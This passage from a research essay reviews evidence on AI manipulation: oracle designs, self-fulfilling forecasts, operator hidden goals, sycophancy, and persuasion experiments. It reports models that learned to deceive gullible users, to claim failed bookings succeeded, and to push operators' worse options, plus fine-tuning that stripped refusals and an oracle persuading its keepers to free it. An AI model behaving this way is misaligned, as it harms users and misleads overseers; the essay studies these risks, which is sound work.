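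Bengio and colleagues offer a partial answer. In the 2025 paper, they propose that the system suggest experiments according to how much they would reduce its uncertainty, and that people decide whether to carry them out. The 2026 paper also gives a mathematical argument about harms that a single wrong answer could not cause, because the system would have to underestimate the danger many times in a coordinated way. Few of the predictors that training could produce would do this by accident. If R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any given level of training error, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. For example, if R were one in a million and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a thousand.

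The inequality is sound, but its usefulness depends on C, which nobody has measured. Bengio and colleagues argue that C should be small because nothing in the training rewards harmful results. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that training for accuracy favours planners, C could be large. But their examples, which involve steering thoughts and magnets, show that a good predictor has to plan, not that it has to plan what people will do with its answers. The 2026 paper sets out requirements rather than a finished design, so the disagreement is theoretical for now.

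### Influence through answers

Older work calls systems like this oracles. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom define an oracle as an AI system that acts on the world only by answering questions. Its answers still affect the world because people use them to make decisions. An oracle with the goal of gaining more freedom could try to persuade its keepers to grant it, or give answers that gradually led to its release. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for oracle AI* (2013), Armstrong warns that people would remain vulnerable to such tricks and might also become dependent on the oracle. He still considers oracles strictly safer than AI systems that can act in other ways.

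This worry applies mainly to an oracle that already has goals. Bengio and colleagues reply in the 2026 paper that earlier work tried to contain a finished superintelligence, while they want to train a system that never develops preferences about the world. The system would also keep no memory between questions, which would make a long campaign of persuasion harder.

Self-fulfilling forecasts are a different problem, because they can arise without a hidden goal. Suppose a trusted system publishes the chance that a certain bank will fail this month. If it publishes 20%, a few customers withdraw their money and the chance of failure is in fact 20%. If it publishes 99%, nearly everyone rushes to withdraw and the chance is in fact 99%. Both forecasts are accurate, so accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer the 20% forecast, even though publishing the 99% forecast would almost certainly ruin the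 bank.

The logarithmic score makes matters worse if used carelessly. The average score would be about −0.50 for the forecast of 20% and about −0.06 for the forecast of 99%, because nearly certain events are easier to predict. A system rewarded for its accuracy after publication would therefore do better by causing the bank run. Bengio and colleagues note in their 2025 paper that a system seeking to maximise its long-term accuracy might try to make the world more predictable.

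Consequence-invariant training removes that reward, but the system still needs a way to choose between the two forecasts. The 2025 paper suggests asking a hypothetical question, such as how likely the bank would be to fail if nobody ever saw the forecast. The answer cannot be self-fulfilling, but it may be wrong once people read it. Also, if the system is certain that people will see the forecast, the hypothetical situation has zero probability. The conditional probability is then zero divided by zero, which is undefined, so any answer fits.

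In the 2026 paper's approach, the system estimates what would happen if each possible forecast were published, using the same "do" notation as in Dana's case. Separate software then chooses between the accurate forecasts by written rules, and would presumably publish 20%. This is sensible, but choosing a forecast for its consequences is steering. The predictor may have no preference about the bank, but the whole system, including the software, does. The public is protected because people can inspect the rules and check that preference.

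### Accurate predictions in the wrong hands

People can also supply the missing goal. A dishonest fund manager could ask Scientist AI how likely Dana is to move her money after each of the messages, then send her the message with the highest probability. All of the system's answers would be truthful. The manager could even automate this with a short program that queries Scientist AI, sends the message, enters Dana's reply and repeats the process. Together, the predictor and the program would make a manipulative agent, even though the predictor had not changed.

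Bengio and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities in the 2025 paper, citing propaganda tailored to influence elections and users who repeatedly ask the system what an agent would do and then do it. Their main reply is a guardrail in which a second copy of Scientist AI would estimate the harm an answer might cause, and the system would withhold the answer if the risk was too high. They add that technical measures will not be enough without laws and other social controls. The 2026 paper's guarantees do not cover deliberate misuse or the safety of agents that people build around the predictor.

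A guardrail could probably stop an explicit request for propaganda. It would be less reliable for questions that also have honest uses. A consumer adviser who wanted to warn customers about false deadlines might ask exactly the same question as the fund manager. Telling the two apart would require knowing who was asking and what they would do with the answer.

So a pure predictor could be safe in the sense that it doesn't manipulate anyone on its own, but still supply most of what a manipulator needs. This supports the planning view, because turning accurate predictions about messages into manipulation takes only a simple rule for choosing which message to send. Tests of the predictor alone would therefore miss a danger that appears only when someone connects the predictor to a goal and an audience.

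### Counsel and manipulation

A constraint against manipulation is useful only if somebody can say what it forbids. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that anyone can do this precisely. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, he argues that there is no principled line between good counsel and manipulation because human goals are too unsettled. What people want depends on what they have heard and experienced, and even learning a plain fact can change it.

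Byrnes thinks that the ordinary idea of manipulation relies on a mistaken picture of free will. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, people attribute the act to Bob's will rather than Ahmed's. This treats a person's will as uncaused, but Ahmed's wishes always have causes, including his upbringing, his friends and whether he has had lunch. The better a system can predict how each of these affects him, the less sense it makes to say that only some of his choices are truly his own. Byrnes adds that whether people call influence "counsel" or "manipulation" tends to depend on whether they like it.

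Byrnes then considers several possible definitions. One compares what a person wants after talking to the system with what she would have wanted if it had said nothing, but this would also penalise the system for telling her the truth. Another is based on whether the system moves her towards what she would conclude after unlimited reflection. Byrnes finds this worth considering, but it is unclear that such reflection would have a definite result, and he does not know how to train a system to aim for it. A third requires the system not to care what she ends up believing. Byrnes likes much about this idea, but such a system would not teach her anything difficult, because that requires caring whether she understands.

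His practical fear is that a powerful system could have a genuine aversion to manipulation and still manipulate people. If it also had another strong goal, it might gradually shift people's values while regarding each step as helpful advice. If he is right, this strengthens the planning view, because there would be no distinct class of manipulative acts for a separate capability to cover, only influence used to pursue various goals.

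One reply to Byrnes's essay points out that deception can be described without any theory of free will. A speaker says something false or misleading, and the listener forms a false belief and acts on it in a way that serves the speaker. Dana may be unsure what she wants from retirement, but whether the fund closes on Friday is a matter of fact. This description covers the false deadline and probably the misleading selection of facts. It doesn't cover an open guilt trip, or a system that gradually changes what someone wants without telling her anything false.

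For those cases, another reply is to ask which ways of changing her mind the person herself would trust. It draws on a principle from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. If a person learns that her future probability for a claim will be p, her present probability should also be p, provided she trusts whatever is going to change her mind. For example, if Dana learned that tomorrow she would think there was an 80% chance that the fund was bad value, she should give it that chance today. She would accept this if she expected to spend the evening reading about fees, but not if she expected to spend it drunk or being frightened by a salesman. Similarly, many people refuse heroin because they know it would make them want more, and they don't trust that way of coming to want something.

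This is the best answer to Byrnes, because it allows people's goals to change and restricts only how they change. It doesn't draw a sharp line, since people disagree about which influences to trust, and a patient system might gradually change which ones they trust. Testers can recognise an invented deadline as manipulation without a sharp line, but Byrnes needs one because he wants to build the constraint into a superintelligence that might search for any gap in it. He agrees that asking which influences people trust is probably more helpful than asking what counts as manipulation, but he still doesn't know how to give such a system a motive based on that trust.

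## The view that manipulation depends on conduct and setting more than on capability

Small, cheap language models can write manipulative messages such as "the fund closes tonight". Some people think this ability is now so common that it explains little about how much manipulation happens. They think the amount depends on whether a system sends such messages, whom it sends them to and what access it has to people.

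Some rough arithmetic supports them. Suppose the company has a million customers like Dana, and its assistant talks to each of them once and invents a deadline in 1% of those conversations. The deadline raises the chance of a purchase by 25 percentage points, so it causes about 2,500 extra purchases (1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.25). Better wording could multiply that figure by at most 3.6, because 10% of customers would buy the fund anyway, and even a message that worked on everybody would add only 90 points. Inventing a deadline in every conversation would multiply it by 100.

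The calculation gives a different result for things that people almost never do. If a message could get one person in 100,000 to hand their life savings to a stranger, a more skilful message might persuade a thousand times as many people.

### Persuasive skill and real influence

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader version of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They expect AI capabilities to keep growing, but they think people can use methods that already work elsewhere to stop capable systems from gaining much power. One is the security principle of "least privilege", which gives a system access only to what its task requires. Under this principle, a savings assistant might see Dana's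 balance but not her medical history, and might be unable to contact her unless she wrote first.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They object that participants in tests of persuasion often have little or nothing to lose. In one set of tests, some people only had to say whether they believed a claim, and others gave up a £20 bonus to charity. Persuading someone to hand over their savings is presumably harder. If they are right, a score on such a test is weak evidence of how dangerous an AI is, and a developer could reasonably stop tracking persuasion as a dangerous capability, as OpenAI has done.

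The prediction now seems less likely to hold than it did. Simon mentions a 2026 experiment in which chatbots were better than experienced campaigners at getting people to donate money. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that people often give money away willingly, so a donation is not clearly against the donor's interests. That is a fair reply, but it makes the prediction hard to test, because researchers cannot ethically persuade people to make ruinous choices.

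Simon's own argument is mainly about attention. In the experiments, researchers pay people to talk to a chatbot, while a real campaign has to get people's attention first. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching voters, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 by traditional methods. Machine-written text costs almost nothing, so if writing the messages were the main expense, the saving should be far larger than a quarter to a half. This is good evidence about messages to strangers, but it is weaker for an assistant like Dana's, because she opens the conversation herself and wants advice.

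### What the operator and the memory add

An assistant on a company's website works under instructions that the customer never sees, written by its operator, the business that deploys it. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how a single sentence in those instructions can change the assistant's advice. They gave 15 models 540 everyday decisions, each with two options, and recorded which option each model recommended when it had no goal. They then told the model to get the customer to take the other option. In one case, an airline customer who is short of money asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without a goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. With the goal, it advised the customer to take the voucher "considering how tight things are right now".

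Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the operator's choice. Among the nine open models, the share of replies that pushed it rose from 13.9% with no goal to 54.1% with a goal.

To test whether models targeted vulnerable customers, Jiang and colleagues wrote each customer's message in two versions, one saying, for example, that money was extremely tight and the other that it was not an issue. They counted how often replies used the customer's situation to persuade them, then compared how much the goal raised that rate for vulnerable customers and for the others. For the open models, the rise was 10.4 percentage points larger for customers with money trouble and 6.7 points larger for those in distress. But the models exploited customers who said they didn't understand the subject slightly less than those who said they did, and having nobody to talk to made no difference. The models seem to have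 used whatever gave them a convenient reason more than they systematically searched for weakness.

The differences between models are hard to explain if manipulation depends mainly on ability. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol pushed the hidden goal in at most 2.1% of replies, however the researchers worded the instruction, while Google's three Gemini models did so in 86.5% to 91.4% under a plain instruction. GPT-6.1-sol could surely have written the sentence about the voucher. The customers were scripted, so these results don't measure harm, but they do show how little an operator has to add to get some models to push a hidden goal.

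Memory changes a model's conduct too. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, by counting only agreement that the user's claim did not deserve. Across 14 models, putting a profile of the user directly before the question raised such agreement by about 7 percentage points. Long analytical text slightly lowered it, so the amount of text was not the cause. Simon reports that personalising arguments made a chatbot only a little more persuasive in a very large experiment. If both results hold up, what an assistant remembers about Dana may affect how readily it gives in to her more than how well it can tailor a persuasive message to her.

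### Trust and repeated contact in real conversations

A short experiment can't easily reproduce months of trust. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) instead analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, during one week of December 2025. They studied whether conversations give someone false beliefs or value judgements that are not really her own, or lead her to act against her values. A transcript rarely reveals what somebody values or does next, so they mostly measured the potential for these effects. An AI model rated each conversation from "none" to "severe", and more than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's.

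| What the conversation may distort | A severe case | How often severe potential occurred | How often there were signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The assistant confirms a delusion | About 1 in 1,300 | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | The user leaves moral judgement to the assistant | About 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | The user leaves many personal decisions to the assistant | About 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 5,600 |

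The last column also includes conversations with only moderate potential, and it probably understates the problem because few people return to tell a chatbot that they regret taking its advice. Severe cases were rare, but a service that handles 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% in software development, the most common use of Claude.

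Sharma and colleagues expected four conditions to make things worse: a vulnerable user, emotional attachment, dependence on the assistant, and treating it as an authority. All four were correlated with higher rates, but they may not be the cause, since vulnerable people may simply bring harder problems. Repetition also seems to matter. In some of the worst cases, Claude spent 30 to 50 exchanges or more confirming that relatives or government agencies were plotting against the user, and the user's story grew with every confirmation.

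Whether to call this manipulation is debatable. Anthropic writes in its summary of the study that "users are not being passively manipulated", because they ask for verdicts and scripts and accept them with little resistance. But an assistant that would have confirmed any theory the user brought is careless about reasons in the way Klenk describes, though it is doubtful that it aims to make the user believe anything. For people who stress conduct and setting, the label matters less than the fact that an agreeable assistant and a trusting user produced the damage without unusual skill at persuasion.

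Users gave more thumbs-ups than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential. Ratings fell below average when people seemed to have acted against their values or adopted judgements that were not their own, but stayed high when people had taken on false beliefs and acted on them.

### Training on approval

Those ratings matter because developers can train models on them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress in social knowledge to be slow, partly because it may require experiments on people, which society will limit. But a chat service can collect its users' reactions continuously, and a model trained on those reactions will drift towards whatever users reward.

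Suppose the company trains Dana's assistant to get thumbs-ups. Honest advice gets a thumbs-up from 70% of customers. Praising whatever plan the customer has gets one from 90% of gullible customers, who make up 2% of the total, but from only 20% of the rest.

| What the assistant does | Share of customers who give a thumbs-up |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone honest advice | 70.0% |
| Praises everyone's plan | 21.4% |
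| Praises only the gullible customers' plans | 70.4% |

The assistant gets the most reward by flattering only gullible users, if it can identify them. The gain is small because there are few such users, but training still encourages this behavior, even if nobody at the company intends it.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) observed this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. They trained it further in repeated rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In conversations about personal problems, it learned to encourage things like drug use and violence when the user seemed gullible, while still giving everyone else sensible advice. It learned this even when only 2% of users were gullible. In another setting, where a booking tool failed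 and users could not see the failure, the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through or to talk people out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

Williams and colleagues tried two obvious fixes, and neither worked well. Mixing safety data into the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour, though it raised the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations sometimes made the manipulation subtler.

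Targeting was fairly easy in the simulation because the users' background descriptions hinted at whether they were gullible. Real people don't come with such descriptions, although the customers in Jiang and colleagues' scenarios revealed quite a lot in one sentence. The model had only 8 billion parameters, yet it learned to pick out victims within a few rounds. The targeting therefore owed more to the reward than to any exceptional ability, which supports the case for conduct and setting.

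*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) found something similar with audiences instead of individual users. El and Zou tuned models to win simulated sales, votes and social media engagement, and the winning models became less honest even when instructed to stay truthful. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% increase in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation.

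It is less clear how much ordinary training on approval contributes to manipulation. Most developers have used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training moves the model towards the kind they prefer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that this increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are more common among the model's highly rated answers than among its answers overall. For example, if 30% of a model's answers flatter the user but 50% of the top-rated ones do, training on those ratings will increase flattery. OpenAI had to withdraw updates that had made its models too flattering, and *Position* (2026) treats this as a sign that the problem is not a rare edge case.

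But the raters favour flattery only slightly. In three sets of human comparisons, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that people preferred the more agreeable answer by margins of 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, often in cases where agreement was right. The preference also depended heavily on who was rating. When a user made a mistaken moral claim, voters on the public website Chatbot Arena favoured agreement by 23.4 points, while the annotators of a dataset called Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable answer.

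Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each stage of training and found that sycophancy had reached 92% or more of its later level before preference training began. Preference training raised it in only four of nine comparisons. In these models, sycophancy seems to come mostly from the text and sample answers they learned to imitate.

This doesn't overturn the result of Williams and colleagues, who trained models much more directly for approval, and with users who rewarded harmful answers. Flattery is also milder than lying about a booking. Training heavily for approval can evidently produce manipulation that nobody asked for, but a model that flatters its users may have learned to do so in another way.

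### Whether some models are simply more manipulative

If training shapes conduct, one might expect some models to be manipulative across settings, so that a test in one setting would identify them. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) tested this in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, using 13,590 scenarios that placed six models in six environments. They varied the instructions, from forbidding manipulation to permitting it; the reward for success, from none to high; and the task, from one a model could win honestly to one it probably couldn't.

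| Environment | What the researchers counted | What made the most difference |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over tokens | Overstating one's valuation by more than 10% | A penalty for misstatements |
| Village with a common fund | Keeping tokens instead of contributing them | The instructions |
| Sorting a user's email | Keeping messages on a certain topic from the user | The instructions |
| Selling a product | False or misleading answers to a buyer | How bad the product was |
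| Debating a false claim | Moving AI jurors towards the claim | What the jurors believed beforehand |
| Choosing a candidate | Rating a favoured candidate above similar ones | The quality of the candidates |

Zaman and colleagues ranked six models by how manipulative they were in each of the first five environments they built, leaving out the email task. They compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The average over the ten pairs of environments was 0.055. The most manipulative model in the debate was the least manipulative in sales.

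With only six models, two random rankings will typically have a correlation about 0.45 above or below zero, so the correlation between any one pair of environments is weak evidence. The average across pairs is more reliable, and it counts against a strong general tendency to manipulate, though not against a weak one. A more serious problem is that the environments may not measure the same thing. The debate score depends on success in moving the jurors, which is closer to efficacy than to propensity, and keeping one's tokens in the village is selfish but not obviously manipulative. These differences may explain some of the disagreement between the rankings.

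The finding about causes is more useful. The instructions and real penalties mattered most in the top three rows of the table, where a model misrepresents its intentions or acts against others' interests. The difficulty of the task mattered most in the bottom three, where a model distorts facts or judgements about something outside itself.

In the bargaining game, each side states how much it values 100 tokens and receives a share in proportion. If both value them at 50 and say so, each gets 50 tokens, but a side that claims 150 instead gets 75. A penalty of 250 makes lying pointless, since there are only 100 tokens to win, and with that penalty the five models that reason before answering almost stopped lying. When a model was selling a defective product, every true answer endangered the sale, and that pressure had more effect than the wording of the instructions.

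Zaman and colleagues worked out this division from the first five environments. Before running the email test, they predicted that instructions would matter more than difficulty there, and instructions mattered about six times as much. The overall gap between the two groups is still not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.106), because there are so few environments.

They also found that telling a model it would be scored had little effect, while penalties built into the game did have an effect. Jiang and colleagues' results seem to conflict with the finding about scoring. The open models pushed the operator's choice in 69.3% of replies when the instructions promised 100 points for success, up from 54.1%. But those instructions also told the model to think about what the customer believed, wanted and feared, which may have caused the increase instead.

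### Harmful persuasion on request

Some people will ask a model to manipulate others for them. In *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (FAR.AI, 2025), Kowal, Timm and colleagues tested how models respond to such requests. They told a model to persuade a user of one of 600 statements, ranging from "cake is better than pie" to statements encouraging kidnapping for ransom. A second model played the user, and a third judged whether the replies contained an attempt to persuade.

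The test doesn't measure whether the attempt works, so real people don't have to hear arguments for terrorism, and the results don't depend on a simulated user's change of mind, which may not resemble a human's. The test also doesn't separate honest arguments from manipulative ones, but this matters less for topics like kidnapping, which few honest arguments support.

In August 2025, even Claude 4 Opus, a cautious model, tried to persuade in about 30% of cases on the most clearly harmful topics. GPT-4o refused 10% to 40% of the time, depending on the topic, but almost never refused after the researchers trained it further on harmful examples. This training mostly removed the refusals and presumably taught GPT-4o little about persuading people.

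*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, February 2026) has the latest results, from tests of three models that newer ones have since replaced. On the clearly harmful topics, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never attempted to persuade, while Gemini 3 Pro did so almost every time. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro had done so in 35% of cases. Gemini's rate showed no steady trend between releases, and Gemini 3's rate fell from about 90% to about 25% when the researchers switched from low to high reasoning effort.

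Such swings are much easier to explain by how carefully each developer trained the model to refuse than by ability, which presumably did not rise and fall with each release.

### How far ability still matters

Ability still matters. Even a model that rarely manipulates people must be able to do it, and that ability may well grow. Williams and colleagues expect stronger training methods to make manipulation more effective rather than less common. Kowal and colleagues note that in Google's own tests, the average odds of changing someone's belief roughly doubled between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, though the margins of error were too wide to establish a real difference.

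Ability may also change how a model behaves. In the bargaining game of Zaman and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B was the only model that did not reason before answering, and the only one that hardly reacted to the penalty. Its lies were small. Four of the five reasoning models usually told enormous lies when lying benefited them and stopped when it did not. One model without reasoning is weak evidence, but the reasoning models behaved as a more capable system would under the planning view.

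People who stress conduct can accept all this and still say that ability sets an upper limit, and that most models now have so much ability that conduct and setting decide what happens. The gap between GPT-6.1-sol and the Gemini models is good evidence for that, at least where the manipulation is as simple as recommending a worse refund. It is much weaker evidence about getting people to do things they would almost never do, because success in those cases is so rare that greater skill could still multiply it many times over.

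Their reply also assumes that good conduct will last and that people control the setting. Further training removed GPT-4o's refusals, and anyone with a copy of a model can attempt the same, so ability remains the better guide to what a determined user could get out of it. An agent with internet access can also reach people without an operator connecting it to them. The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute describes how, in July 2026, agents in a deliberately permissive test there acted against real people without anyone telling them to. The case for looking at conduct and setting first is therefore strongest for an assistant like Dana's, which talks only to the company's customers, and weakest for an agent that can choose whom to contact.

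## Whether understanding people is enough to steer them

An agent that can choose whom to contact still has to find out what would influence each person. On the planning view, any sufficiently capable system will learn this, and its power to steer people will grow with its understanding of them. Recent experiments suggest that the two are less closely linked. Some models are good at working out hidden information but bad at using what they know. Another model persuaded people at least as well as humans did, though it asked them almost nothing about themselves.

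### Finding out what someone is hiding

In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen (2025) describes games in which her team at AISI studied 16,000 people who held secret information and had an incentive not to share it if their conversation partner was an AI. She reports that the AI systems were superhuman at extracting the secrets but gives no success rates, so it is unclear how much better they were than human players.

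Winning these games takes more than insight. People had a reason to keep quiet only when talking to an AI, so a model could win by passing for a human, even if it wasn't especially good at reading hints. Gausen counts the result as evidence about deception. Getting someone to give up a secret is also a form of influence, so the result can't show that understanding came before influence.

A system may not need to infer much about people if they will tell it about themselves. An assistant could learn what Dana fears about retirement by asking her. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025), researchers randomly assigned 502 people to 12 chatbots, which combined three language models with four sets of instructions. The chatbots built to draw out personal details succeeded.

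The party game Chameleon better separates learning a secret from keeping one. Every player except the Chameleon knows a secret word, and the players give clues about it. The Chameleon tries to guess the word, while the others try to identify the Chameleon without giving the word away. Mustafa Karabag and Ufuk Topcu had language models play it, according to *Study Shows Strategic Weakness in AI During Deception Games* (2025), from UT Austin's Center for Autonomy. As the Chameleon, the models guessed the word about 87% of the time, probably partly because their opponents, also language models, often revealed too much.

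*SocialGym* (2026) reports that in games where nobody had used the secret word as a clue, players run by GPT-4o still stated it in the open discussion 96% of the time. Players run by the later GPT-5-mini did so 68% of the time. Six other models played a similar game about a secret location, and in 11% to 78% of games they gave the location away before the spy had named it.

These models had all the information they needed but failed to choose what to leave out, which an assistant must do to sell Dana the fund with a misleading selection of true facts. The improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5-mini is too little evidence for a trend, and neither model is among today's strongest. But the results are evidence against the idea that a system good at uncovering information will automatically be good at controlling what others learn.

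### Forecasting what people will believe

Psychologists often test theory of mind with a story in which a girl called Sally puts a marble in a basket and someone moves it to a box while she is away. They then ask where Sally will look for it. Moore, Cooper and colleagues point out in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) that one can answer correctly without attributing any belief to Sally, by following the rule that people look for things where they last saw them. They also review earlier research in which language models passed written versions of this test but performed inconsistently on slightly altered ones.

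Predicting how a real conversation will change someone's mind is closer to what a manipulator needs. For *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) collected 1,035 conversations between GPT-4o and people in the United States and Britain. Each person chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with a related statement, such as that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high. After exchanging 5 to 10 messages with GPT-4o, they rated the statement again. In some conversations, GPT-4o had a hidden aim, either harmful, such as pushing expensive products, or helpful, such as pointing out cheaper ones.

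Four models then read each conversation and the person's first rating, and predicted the second rating. In half of the tests, they also received a profile with the person's demographic details and personality scores.

| Model | Correlation with actual shifts, without profile | Correlation with profile | Average shift predicted without profile (actual: 3.3 points) | Typical error without profile |
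|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.45 | 2.0 | 20.0 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 0.41 | 5.5 | 21.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.43 | 6.1 | 21.9 points |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 3.2 | 21.3 points |

The correlations show that the forecasts were better than chance, but the errors are a reason for caution. People's shifts had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so someone who ignored the conversations and predicted a shift of 3.3 points for everybody would have had a typical error of about 22 points. Llama's error was barely smaller than that, and GPT-4o's was smaller by only about 2 points. Shen and colleagues write in their abstract that the models systematically underestimate how much people's beliefs move, but in their own figures only GPT-4o does, while Gemini and Llama overestimate it.

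There was no comparison with human forecasters, and it is hard to know how well anyone could do. People's ratings are noisy, since someone may answer 60 one day and 70 another without having changed her mind. If half the variance in the shifts were such noise, even a perfect forecaster would reach a correlation of only about 0.71 (the square root of 0.5), and 0.46 would be fairly good.

The task was also easier than a manipulator's because the models made their forecasts after reading the whole conversation, including anything the person said about being convinced. A model could do well on this benchmark without being able to compare possible messages before sending one, which Dana's assistant must do.

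Shen and colleagues also tested whether existing methods for detecting manipulation could be used to identify the conversations that had changed people's minds the most. They used prompts from four earlier projects to produce scores for qualities such as truthfulness and manipulative language. Only a general persuasiveness rating correlated with the size of the shift, and only weakly (0.14). Akbulut and colleagues similarly found that the frequency of manipulative cues does not consistently predict how well manipulation works. The ability to recognise manipulation therefore seems largely separate from the ability to predict whether it will work on someone.

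### Choosing what to tell a listener

The most direct test of whether steering people depends on understanding them is a game called MindGames. A persuader tries to get a listener to choose a particular proposal out of three by deciding which facts to reveal. The persuader knows all nine facts about how the three proposals affect three things the listener may care about, while the listener knows only five of them.

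In one version, the proposals concern AI policy, and the listener likes fast development, safety and public trust. She doesn't know that proposal A speeds up development, that B speeds up development and increases trust, or that C makes AI less safe. The persuader wants her to choose A. If she adds a point for each known effect she likes and subtracts one for each she dislikes, her scores might look like this.

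| Proposal | Before the persuader speaks | After she learns the facts about A and C | After she learns all four facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The persuader wins only in the middle column. If it shares no facts, she stays with C, and if it shares them all, she chooses B. To win, it must therefore select true facts that lead her to a choice she would reject if fully informed, so the task tests one kind of manipulation as well as understanding.

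Moore and colleagues tested o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025, as the persuader in a series of games. In half the games, the persuader could see what the listener knew and wanted. In the rest, it had to ask or infer this. The first listener was a program that always chose the best proposal given the facts it had. It answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, and flattery and emotional appeals had no effect on it. The researchers ran about 200 games in each condition and compared o3 with 124 human persuaders.

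In the second experiment, with 152 participants, people replaced the program and played someone whose values the researchers had assigned. In the third, with 79 participants, listeners acted on their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey.

| Listener | Did the persuader know what the listener knew and wanted? | Success of o3 | Success of human persuaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational program | No | 6% | 29% |
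| Rational program | Yes | 65% | 22% |
| Person playing a role | No | 51% | 34% |
| Person playing a role | Yes | 66% | 35% |
| Person with her own values | No | 43% | 37% |
| Person with her own values | Yes | 94% | 54% |

When o3 had to find out what the program knew and wanted, it did no better than a player revealing facts at random, who would win about 10% of the time or slightly less. It did ask questions, averaging 4.7 per game against the humans' 6.1, but it also revealed 5.3 facts to their 2.5, and a persuader can lose the game by revealing too much. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025), which introduced the game, found that OpenAI's earlier o1-preview also did worse than humans.

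Once o3 could see the program's knowledge and values, its success rate rose to 65%, so it could evidently use an understanding of the listener when given one. Knowing what the listener knew and wanted was not enough for the human persuaders. They had the same information and succeeded only 22% of the time, slightly less often than when they had to find it out for themselves.

When its listeners were people, o3 no longer needed to find out much about them. In the second experiment, when it had no information about the listener, it asked only 0.4 questions per game, yet it persuaded 51% of listeners. Moore and colleagues calculated that the rational program, given the same facts, would have chosen o3's proposal in 2% of those games. Their explanations include that people said what they wanted without being asked, and that they were willing to go along with the persuader when two proposals looked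 equally good.

The listeners never chose a worse option than the program would have chosen, and in 19% of games they chose a better one, so o3 had not fooled them into bad choices. Its success in this experiment is therefore good evidence that it could influence people, but not that it could manipulate them.

Listeners with their own values could also change what they cared about, so the persuader could win by arguing that safety matters more than speed. With these listeners, o3 revealed about five facts per game whether or not it knew anything about them. This approach worked rather well on ordinary people, though it failed on a careful program. Moore and colleagues suggest that the volume of information may itself have persuaded people, or that o3 reused familiar arguments on the topic.

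The evidence is stronger for some rows than for others. The researchers excluded many games with human listeners, mostly because the listener's first choice didn't match her assigned or estimated values. The 94% in the last row comes from only 18 games. When o3 had no information about human listeners, its lead over human persuaders was not statistically significant in either experiment. There was also no control group of people who chose again without hearing from a persuader, so the success rates don't directly measure how effective the persuasion was.

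Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 may associate cues with behaviour without a causal model of how beliefs and wants produce it. But they accept that o3 might instead have struggled to plan several steps ahead, keep track of what it had learned or deal with such an unhelpful listener. The finding that persuasion can succeed without any of these abilities is more secure. It fits Gausen's account of AISI's largest persuasion study, in which further training made small open models as persuasive as the most advanced ones. The training seems unlikely to have also given them an equally good understanding of people.

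### Whether tailoring a message helps

If understanding people makes them easier to steer, messages tailored to them should persuade them more than generic ones. The evidence for this conflicts. According to Shen and colleagues, a 2024 study by Sandra Matz and colleagues found that advertisements tailored to people's psychological traits could be more persuasive on consumer, health and political topics. In the same year, Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts got mixed results with short political messages, because the generic ones were already persuasive.

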